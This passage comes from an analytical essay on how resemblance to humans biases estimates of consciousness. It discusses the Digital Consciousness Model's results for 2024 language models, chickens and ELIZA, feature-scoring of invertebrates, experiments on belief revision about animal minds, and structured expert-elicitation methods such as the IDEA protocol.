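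The two groups differed more clearly on what AI could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no task in the survey that a majority of AI researchers thought required it. Someone who thinks only a conscious being can write a complex book has to conclude that a machine that writes one is conscious. Most of the researchers could be impressed by the book without changing their credence that the machine is conscious. The book might still influence their credence, though, just as many animal researchers said that facial expressions had influenced them but were not necessary for emotions.

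The AI specialists expected their own group's median estimate for 2040 to be 32%, but it was 50%. Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may keep people from voicing high estimates, making such estimates seem rarer than they are. Alternatively, the specialists may not have realised how many believers had joined the survey.

### How the Digital Consciousness Model works

Shiller and colleagues published the first results of their Digital Consciousness Model in January 2026. They define consciousness as subjective experience.

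The calculation starts from 206 indicators, the properties closest to what someone can observe. Examples are whether the system consists mainly of carbon-based molecules, whether it represents itself differently from other agents, and how well it solves a set of visual puzzles. For most indicators, experts gave the probability that the system has the property. Sixteen experts assessed the language models of 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, though only six answered every question. The researchers themselves supplied the answers for humans and for ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, because they thought those answers would be uncontroversial.

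The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, including intelligence, self-modelling and biological similarity. Seventy subfeatures link the indicators to these features and limit the influence of any one group of tests. If there were 20 tests of grammar and 2 of meaning, for example, a plain count would measure linguistic ability almost entirely by grammar. Treating grammar and meaning as separate subfeatures prevents this.

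Features then count for or against consciousness according to 13 stances, which are views about which features matter and how much. Some stances are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory. Others are rules of thumb, such as the idea that a system is more likely to be conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person.

The researchers rated every link between a feature and consciousness on two nine-step scales. "Support" is how many times more common the feature is among conscious systems than among others. "Demandingness" is how rare the feature is among systems that are not conscious. Together, the ratings determine the likelihood ratio. For a feature with strong support and strong demandingness, the ratio is about 6.7 if the system has the feature and 0.3 if it doesn't. If support is equally strong but most systems that are not conscious also have the feature,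 the ratios are about 1.1 and 0.14. Having the feature is then hardly any evidence of consciousness, but lacking it is strong evidence against it.

Shiller and colleagues gave every system the same starting probability of one sixth, or odds of 1 to 5. The presence of a single feature with a ratio of 6.7 would raise this probability to 57%, and its absence would lower it to about 6%. They chose one sixth partly because a very high or very low starting point would have bunched the results together and made the systems harder to compare. They do not claim that it is correct.

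To allow for experts' uncertainty, the researchers ran the calculation hundreds of times. If the experts' average probability for an indicator was 80%, the system was counted as having that indicator in about 80% of the runs. A separate group of 13 consciousness experts rated the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the average ratings to weight the stances when combining them.

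### Results for four systems

The table gives median probabilities of consciousness, all based on a starting probability of one sixth (17%). The likelihood ratio in the last column summarises all the evidence about a system.

| System | Lowest stance | Highest stance | All stances, weighted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% (pure recurrent processing) | 96% (biological analogy) | 85% | 28 |
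| Chickens | 20% (higher-order thought) | 82% (embodied agency) | 49% | 4.6 |
| 2024 language models | 2% (biological analogy, field mechanisms) | 57% (cognitive complexity) | 8% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | – | 3% (pure recurrent processing) | 0.6% | 0.05 |

The pure recurrent processing stance links consciousness to loops that process information repeatedly. The higher-order thought stance links it to representing one's own mental states, and the field mechanisms stance links it to electromagnetic fields in the brain or machine. The names of the other stances are easier to interpret. Embodied agency, for instance, is about controlling a body to pursue goals.

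The evidence counts against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but only modestly. A ratio of 0.43 means that the findings are a little over twice as probable if the systems are not conscious. The evidence against ELIZA is far stronger. (Its overall probability of 0.6% implies a ratio nearer 0.03 than the published 0.05, but either would be strong evidence.)

The figure for humans is only 85% because the calculation treats them as an unfamiliar species about which an observer knows nothing but the indicators. It leaves out people's knowledge, from their own case, that they are conscious. With a starting probability of 50%, the human figure rises to 95%.

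The 8% for language models is the median of the pooled results, not their average. The evidence raised the probability above 17% on four of the 13 stances, one of which reached 57%, and no stance had a median below 2%. Weighting those figures by the experts' plausibility ratings gives an average of roughly 10% or more. The average is the better figure for someone unsure which stance is right, because even a small chance that a favourable stance is correct adds to the probability.

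All these percentages depend heavily on the researchers' choices. When Shiller and colleagues reran the calculation for 11 of the stances with five steps on each scale instead of nine, the figure for humans under global workspace theory fell from about 80% to 40%, and the figure for chickens from about 57% to 30%. The systems stayed in much the same order. Shiller and colleagues do not endorse the percentages, and place more trust in the order and in whether the evidence raised or lowered each probability.

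In August 2026, The Economist published an article that used the same model and indicators with newer data and a calibration process from a version of the model that Shiller and colleagues had not yet released. The January percentages are therefore not estimates for the AI systems of late 2026, and they do not even cover the reasoning models that followed the language models of 2024.

### Two kinds of likeness to humans

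A chicken has a body, a brain and a common ancestor with humans. A language model has none of these but can hold a conversation, which a chicken cannot. The results for the different stances show how much an estimate depends on which of these likenesses to humans someone counts as evidence. Where the researchers describe a stance's result without giving a figure, the table says "raised" or "lowered", relative to the starting 17%.

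| Stance | What counts as evidence | 2024 language models | Chickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | Rich, interrelated processing | 57% | Raised, but below language models |
| Person-like | Traits of human personhood | Raised | Raised, but below language models |
| Computational analogy | Processing information as humans do | Strongly lowered | Raised |
| Biological analogy | Broad similarity to living organisms | 2% | Raised, among their highest |
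| Embodied agency | Controlling a body to reach goals | Lowered | 82% |

Language models scored higher than chickens on only two of the 13 stances, cognitive complexity and the person-like stance. The computational stance does not require a biological system, but it still counted strongly against language models because their internal processing differs from that of humans, even where their conversation is similar. The division is therefore not simply between living things and machines.

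The 13 experts who rated the stances disagreed about which likeness to humans matters. Of the 12 who rated all four of the stances most relevant here, six gave higher total ratings to the biological and embodied stances than to cognitive complexity and the person-like stance, four did the reverse, and two rated the pairs equally. One expert gave cognitive complexity 9 out of 10 and biological analogy 0, while another gave them 4 and 9. If those were the only two stances, the same indicators would produce a probability of 57% for language models with the first expert's weights and 19% with the second's.

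Averaging largely hides this disagreement. The stance rated most plausible on average, computational analogy, received about 11% of the total weight, and the stance rated least plausible, field mechanisms, received 3%. The combined results are therefore close to those the researchers got when they weighted all stances equally.

Fluent language could affect both how experts rate the stances and how they answer questions about indicators. An expert impressed by chatbots might rate the person-like stance as more plausible, although its average rating of 3.9 was well below the 5.5 for biological analogy. One indicator question asks whether a system systematically prefers certain activities, and an expert's answer for a language model depends on what the expert counts as a real preference. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that if this judgment correlates with the expert's views on machine consciousness,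 the bias enters through the indicators. They suggest checking for such a correlation in future work.

They find it somewhat reassuring that neither the person-like stance nor cognitive complexity favoured ELIZA. But ELIZA is an easy case because it followed fixed scripts. This result does not show that the person-like stance would give the right result for a modern chatbot, which imitates people far better.

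### Judging an expert's credence against the model

An expert who started at 50% and accepted the indicator model's likelihood ratio of 0.43 would arrive at a 30% credence that a 2024 language model is conscious, nearly four times the indicator model's 8%. The AI researchers' median of 1% would follow from the same ratio and a starting credence of about 2.3%. The ratio changes somewhat with the starting point, because it comes from combining several stances, but the comparison shows that neither figure is a mistake merely because it differs from 8%.

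Different starting points for animals and machines need more scrutiny. Shiller and colleagues let users start at 90% for chickens and 10% for language models. With the published ratios, chickens would then end at about 98% and language models at about 5%, a gap of 93 percentage points instead of 41. Different starting points may be reasonable if the user has evidence that the indicators leave out. But if the user starts higher for chickens only because they are biologically more like humans, that likeness is counted twice, since biological similarity is already one of the features.

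*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Legg and colleagues, September 2026) presents a second model, which confirms how much estimates depend on theory. The model sorts theories of consciousness into five levels, according to whether they focus on behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the whole organism, or the organism in its environment. It then combines a user's credence in each level with evidence from indicators. In the paper's illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 1% to roughly 80%. The result depends as much on the user's credence in each level as on how the user reads the evidence. Two careful experts could therefore differ by more than 70 points without either relying on an irrelevant cue.

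A fairer test is whether an expert's credence fits the expert's own commitments. An expert who finds only the biological stance plausible, starts at one sixth and accepts the indicator ratings should end at about 2% for a 2024 language model. If this expert says 30% after a long conversation with the model, either the expert found an argument for another stance in the conversation or the conversation changed the credence without one. An expert who instead accepts only the cognitive complexity stance should end at 57%, so an answer of 1% would also need explaining. Perhaps that expert is holding machines to a stricter standard than the stance requires.

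The published data do not allow this test. Shiller and colleagues report how 13 experts rated the stances, but not what credences those experts would give. The two surveys report credences but did not ask respondents to rate the stances.

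## Whether feature scoring and better questions reduce the bias

Feature scores seem less open to bias than credences. A reviewer can record that an injured crab touches its wound without imagining what the crab feels. But people choose the features, weight them and decide which animals have them, and likeness to humans can influence each of these decisions. It can also influence which animals scientists study.

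### Choosing and weighting the features

Every list of features has to start from humans, the only confirmed case of sentience, but some lists stay closer to the human case than others. Fischer and colleagues compare the eight criteria of Birch's framework with an earlier set that Smith and Boyd proposed for vertebrates in 1991. Smith and Boyd looked for opioids, the chemicals that dampen responses to harm in mammals. Under the newer criteria, any chemical that does the same job counts. Brain regions that integrate information also count, though some scientists once thought a neocortex was necessary. An octopus or an insect can therefore meet the newer criteria with a nervous system very unlike a human's.

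Animals that are probably not conscious can also meet the broader definitions. Rats without a working cerebrum still protect themselves flexibly, and cats in the same condition can learn simple associations. Making a list of features fairer to animals distantly related to humans can therefore make each feature weaker evidence of sentience.

Some features still favour animals that resemble people. Rethink Priorities' 53-feature table includes cries and groans in response to harm, which a silent animal cannot produce. It also includes self-recognition, which researchers usually test by secretly marking an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. The animal passes if it touches the mark on its own body. Schukraft points out that this test puts dogs at a disadvantage because they rely more on smell and hearing than on sight. Gorillas mostly fail too, perhaps because they treat eye contact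 as a threat, so the test may underrate even a close relative of humans.

Bias can also enter through the weights given to features. When Duffy calculated sentience probabilities, features that the team was confident about counted five times as much as the rest. Suppose one animal has four of these features and two others, while another has two of them and six others. With equal weights the second animal leads by 8 to 6, but with Duffy's weights the first leads by 22 to 16.

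Unequal weights can be right, since some features are better evidence than others. Equal weights are also a judgement, because they treat having pain receptors and seeking out a painkiller as equally strong evidence. But researchers who already know which animals have which features may favour the features they associate with mammals. They can reduce this bias by fixing the weights before they look at any animal's results, much as the Digital Consciousness Model uses likelihood ratios set in advance. This would stop them from adjusting the weights to get a ranking they like, but they could still overvalue mammal-like features in general.

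### Rating an animal the reviewer recognises

Reviewers usually know which animal they are rating, and the evidence often leaves room for interpretation. For example, fruit flies groom themselves when researchers coat them in dust. Rethink Priorities describes this grooming as probably protective but warns that the movements are highly stereotyped. A reviewer might apply that warning to a fly but not to a cat, even if the evidence were equally weak for both.

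An experiment on ants shows how an animal's species can affect the way researchers interpret a result. Researchers taught ants to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and then moved the food to the other arm. Ants that went the wrong way laid less trail-marking scent, as if they were less sure of their memory. The researchers called it "hard to believe that such tiny-brained animals" could monitor their own certainty, and noted that simpler explanations were possible.

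A specialist can reasonably start with a low credence that ants can do this because ants have small brains. But if the specialist then gives the experiment less weight for the same reason, they have counted brain size twice.

### Unequal research effort

A feature score also depends on what scientists have looked for. Invertebrates make up more than 95% of the animal kingdom, but Arndt and colleagues note that welfare research deals almost exclusively with vertebrates.

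Birds used to be in a similar position. Fischer and colleagues estimate that in 1969 the published evidence would have shown birds meeting only three of the eight criteria with high confidence. Most of that evidence came from pigeons, and nobody had tested whether birds trade off harm against reward or value painkillers when injured. Flies and cockroaches now meet six criteria. The scores alone would put birds in 1969 well below cockroaches today, mainly because scientists had not yet done the relevant experiments on birds.

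The animals most like humans are not always the most studied. For fruit flies, a standard laboratory animal, Rethink Priorities found direct evidence, positive or negative, on 73.4% of the features. This was the most solid evidence for any group in its review. The largest gaps in evidence were for moon jellyfish, spiders and earthworms.

#### What to do with unknown features

The effect of these gaps depends on how a reviewer treats untested features. Suppose two animals each have 16 of the 20 features on a list, but scientists have tested the first animal for all 20 and the second for only 10. If those 10 are a fair sample, the tests will find 8 features in the second animal.

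| | Fully studied animal | Half-studied animal |
|---|---|---|
| Features found | 16 | 8 |
| Features found to be absent | 4 | 2 |
| Unknown features | 0 | 10 |
| Score with unknowns counted as absent | 16 out of 20 (80%) | 8 out of 20 (40%) |
| Score with unknowns left out | 16 out of 20 (80%) | 8 out of 10 (80%) |

Leaving out the untested features gives the right answer here only because the tested ones are a fair sample. If scientists had started with the features they most expected to find, the second animal might have had all 10 of them and scored 100%. A more cautious reviewer would report a range. In the table, the second animal has at least 8 and at most 18 of the features, so its true score is between 40% and 90%.

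Rethink Priorities' results change a good deal when the unknowns are left out. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Animal | Features present | Unknown | Present, as a share of features with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | 71% | 20% | 90% |
| Honeybees | 63% | 31% | 91% |
| Octopuses | 63% | 29% | 89% |
| Crabs | 57% | 37% | 90% |
| Ants | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Cockroaches | 43% | 49% | 84% |
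| *C. elegans* | 41% | 45% | 74% |

Ants move from 21 points behind fruit flies to the top of the table, though reviewers had evidence on only about half of the features in ants. The worm *C. elegans* falls from 2 points behind the cockroach to 10 points behind, which fits better with the much lower credences Davis and Waldhorn gave it.

Across all the groups in the review, the share of unknown features had a correlation of −0.86 with the share present. Much of this correlation arises because reviewers seldom found that an animal lacked a feature, so a group with more unknowns was almost bound to have fewer features present. The raw score therefore largely measures how much research has been done on a group.

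An unknown can still be weak evidence that a feature is absent. Biologists have studied *C. elegans* intensively, but mainly for its genetics. Rethink Priorities suggests that they may not have looked for some features because they thought the worm unlikely to have them. They may have been right, but if they thought so only because a worm is so unlike a person, treating the unknown as evidence of absence would build their assumption into the score.

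For better-studied invertebrates, there is less reason to assume that a feature is absent when evidence for it is missing. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), which updates Birch and colleagues' 2021 review of octopuses and their relatives, reports no case in which the reviewers were confident that a group failed a criterion.

Duffy's probabilities show how much this choice can matter. Duffy gave fruit flies and black soldier flies the same starting distribution, with a median of a little over 30%. After the adjustment for features, the median was 33% for fruit flies and 22% for black soldier flies. The two flies may really differ, but the calculation treated every unknown feature as absent, and scientists have studied fruit flies far more.

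A reviewer could instead estimate an unknown feature from well-studied relatives. If most flies that scientists have tested trade off harm against reward, an untested fly probably does too. This would use common descent to fill a gap in the evidence without raising an animal's score for being close to humans.

### How people revise beliefs about animal minds

Even with a perfect table of features, someone still has to turn it into a probability. In experiments by Leach and colleagues, people revised their beliefs too sceptically when they received hints about animals' minds, though they had not started out as sceptics. Before seeing any hints, meat-eaters put the chance that pigs have the listed capacities at 62% on average, and vegetarians and vegans put it at 68%. The experiments could not show whether these starting beliefs were too low or too high, because the researchers took each person's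 starting belief as given and calculated how far the hints should move it.

In another experiment, 610 meat-eaters judged statements about either pigs or dogs, some of them based on real findings. On average, they gave statements crediting dogs with a capacity a 64% chance of being true, compared with 56% for pigs. But they showed the same bias in revising their beliefs about both animals, so dogs' popularity as pets seems to have raised people's initial estimates without reducing the bias.

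The most useful experiment for separating the effects of evidence and likeness to humans involved 600 people and an invented group called "trablans". Some participants read that trablans were surprisingly intelligent animals, and others that they were surprisingly unintelligent humans. Both groups began with almost the same beliefs about trablans' capacities (63% and 65%) and received the same kinds of hints. When hints suggested that trablans had a capacity, participants adjusted their beliefs by about the right amount for humans but too little for animals. When hints suggested that trablans lacked a capacity, participants adjusted too much in both cases, but more for animals. The evidence did not justify these differences, because the hints were equally reliable for both groups.

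These results have limits. The capacities included planning and tool use as well as emotions, so the experiments were about minds in general more than sentience. All the participants were members of the UK public. In the experiments about pigs, they saw all 16 hints before giving any final answers, so they may have forgotten some. But forgetting would weaken the effect of both kinds of hint, so it cannot easily explain why some hints moved people too far.

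Starting beliefs may explain part of the pattern, because people who start above 50% have more room to move down than up. When Leach and colleagues looked only at capacities that participants initially doubted, the difference between responses to the two kinds of hint shrank from 0.26–0.30 standard deviations to 0.11.

*Chickens Are a Lot Smarter than I Originally Thought* reports large increases in students' belief that chickens experience states such as boredom and happiness, after a class in which the students trained chickens. This does not contradict Leach and colleagues, because a large increase can still be too small. Without a benchmark like theirs, nobody can tell whether the students were too sceptical before the class or too generous after it.

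### Hiding the species

If the word "animal" changes how people respond to the same hint, an organiser could try leaving out the species. Experts would read a description of the nervous system and the experiments, without a name or photograph, and judge how strong the evidence is. The support for this approach comes from judgements about animal minds, but only those made by the public. Besides the work on trablans, it includes Bastian and colleagues' experiment on animals bound for slaughter, which *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* reports had only 66 participants, all students. Leaving the animal's destination out of the description would have prevented the effect.

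It is harder to hide an animal's identity from specialists, who would recognise one that dances to show where food is, or one with eight arms. Removing such details can also remove evidence. A researcher on Rethink Priorities' invertebrate team explained that how much a feature counts often depends substantially on the context in which an animal shows it.

A more serious objection is that hiding the species from experts withholds legitimate evidence. The argument from common descent gives them a reason to treat wound-tending as stronger evidence of sentience in a mammal than in an animal less closely related to humans, but they can't apply that argument without knowing the species.

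The organiser can meet this objection by giving the information in stages. Suppose a specialist first estimates an 80% chance that an unnamed animal is sentient. The organiser then explains how closely the animal is related to humans, and whether the species between them on the evolutionary tree behave in the same way. If the animal probably inherited the behaviour from an ancestor it shares with humans, the specialist might raise the estimate to 86%. The organiser reveals the animal's name last.

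Any further change would need a reason. Suppose the specialist lowers the estimate to 50% after learning that the animal is a trout. There may be a good reason, such as a later study of trout that failed to replicate one of the findings. But if the specialist can only say that a trout doesn't seem like the sort of animal that feels, the drop is probably due to bias.

This would work less well for comparing animals that differ in how closely they are related to humans, because that information can help identify them. An expert told that an animal's ancestors separated from those of humans about 450 million years ago may guess that it is a fish. The method is better suited to animals that are equally related to humans, such as ravens and sparrows, because relatedness doesn't distinguish them and the organiser mainly needs to hide their reputations.

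Randomising the species named in the descriptions is an alternative that does not require secrecy. Half the experts could read that an injured animal is a salmon and half that it is a lizard, with the same findings in both versions. This would measure the average effect of the species on a group of experts, but it would not correct any one person's estimate. It would also require many participants. Leach and colleagues calculated that they needed about 600 for a good chance of detecting the difference between human and animal trablans, and Zipple and colleagues' survey included only 100 researchers. An organiser could get more data from a small group by having each expert judge many descriptions.

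### Separating the steps of a judgement

Asking experts to score the features before they give an overall probability should reduce the influence of first impressions. Waldhorn and colleagues worked in this order and still gave very different answers, but their scores let readers see that they disagreed about what the findings meant rather than the findings themselves. Testing whether the order reduces bias would require comparing their answers with those of a similar group that gave probabilities first.

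Organisers can also ask experts separately for their starting credence, likelihood ratio and final credence. If the three numbers are inconsistent, organisers can ask the expert which one is wrong.

Leach and colleagues tried something close to this with 406 meat-eaters. Participants judged whether each hint was accurate before giving their final beliefs, and afterwards estimated how reliable each kind of hint had been. They rated hints that pigs have a capacity as more accurate than hints that pigs lack one (74% against 66%). Yet they changed their beliefs too little in response to the positive hints, given their own estimates of reliability. Asking people how strong the evidence was therefore exposed the bias but did not remove it. To remove it, an organiser would probably have to show experts what their own reliability estimates imply.

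Experts' stated reasons are also useful, but experts may find them after reaching a conclusion. *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, a survey of researchers in that field, found that 90% agreed that experiments affect their beliefs about animals' cognition, and 66% said the same of their day-to-day experience with animals. One respondent wrote, "I think you can almost always find a scientific paper to confirm your beliefs". Asking experts to write down the evidence on both sides before they choose a number might make it harder to look only for confirming evidence, though an expert with a firm opinion could still choose what to list selectively.

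### Specialists and group methods

Structured group methods have the best record of improving estimates, but that record comes entirely from other fields. One of them, the IDEA protocol, is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question and give private estimates. They then see each other's anonymous answers, discuss the reasons for them and make a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates without asking the group to agree.

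*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of coral-eating starfish that divers would count on one reef. The researchers assigned 76 participants at random to eight groups and later compared their answers with the real figures. In the first round, the typical group average had an error score of 0.032, compared with 0.042 for the median individual. Discussion then corrected some simple misunderstandings. One participant, who had estimated 60 starfish after confusing starfish density with the percentage of coral cover, changed the answer to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

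Surveys of sentience would benefit from the same kind of correction, since respondents often mean different things by "emotion" or "consciousness". Anonymity might also help, because some researchers are uncomfortable discussing their beliefs about animal minds in front of colleagues. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains that its organisers kept scores anonymous to stop peer pressure from distorting them.

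Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If the evidence supports a 70% probability that fish are sentient and ten specialists make unrelated mistakes, their average will probably be close to 70%. If each of them also takes off 20 points because fish have stiff faces, the average will be close to 50%, and their agreement will make it look more reliable than it is. Similarly, participants in the reef forecasts gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 80% of the time but contained it only 69% of the time, for both individuals and groups. Averaging made the best estimates more accurate but did not reduce the overconfidence.

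Recruiting people who study fish and insects might reduce this kind of shared error. Few of the researchers in Zipple and colleagues' survey studied these animals, and the questionnaire had no "don't know" option. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* used the IDEA protocol to estimate how African wildlife fares under different land uses. Its organisers took a better approach by consulting experts on each broad group of species separately and letting them skip any species they did not know well enough.

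Specialists have biases too, since people who think insects might feel may be more likely to study them. Expertise also does not guarantee good estimates. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not the ones their peers had recommended. An organiser should therefore invite specialists on distant animals for their knowledge of the evidence, without automatically giving their probabilities more weight.

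Nobody can check experts' sentience probabilities, but an organiser can check part of their judgement by asking them to predict experimental results. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the IDEA protocol has helped people predict accurately which research findings will hold up when other scientists repeat the work. The organiser could ask similar questions about animals, such as whether an injured salmon or an injured rat will choose water containing a painkiller in a forthcoming experiment. If experts kept predicting too few positive results for fish but not for rats, the organiser would have direct evidence that they underestimate fish, at least in judging which features fish have.
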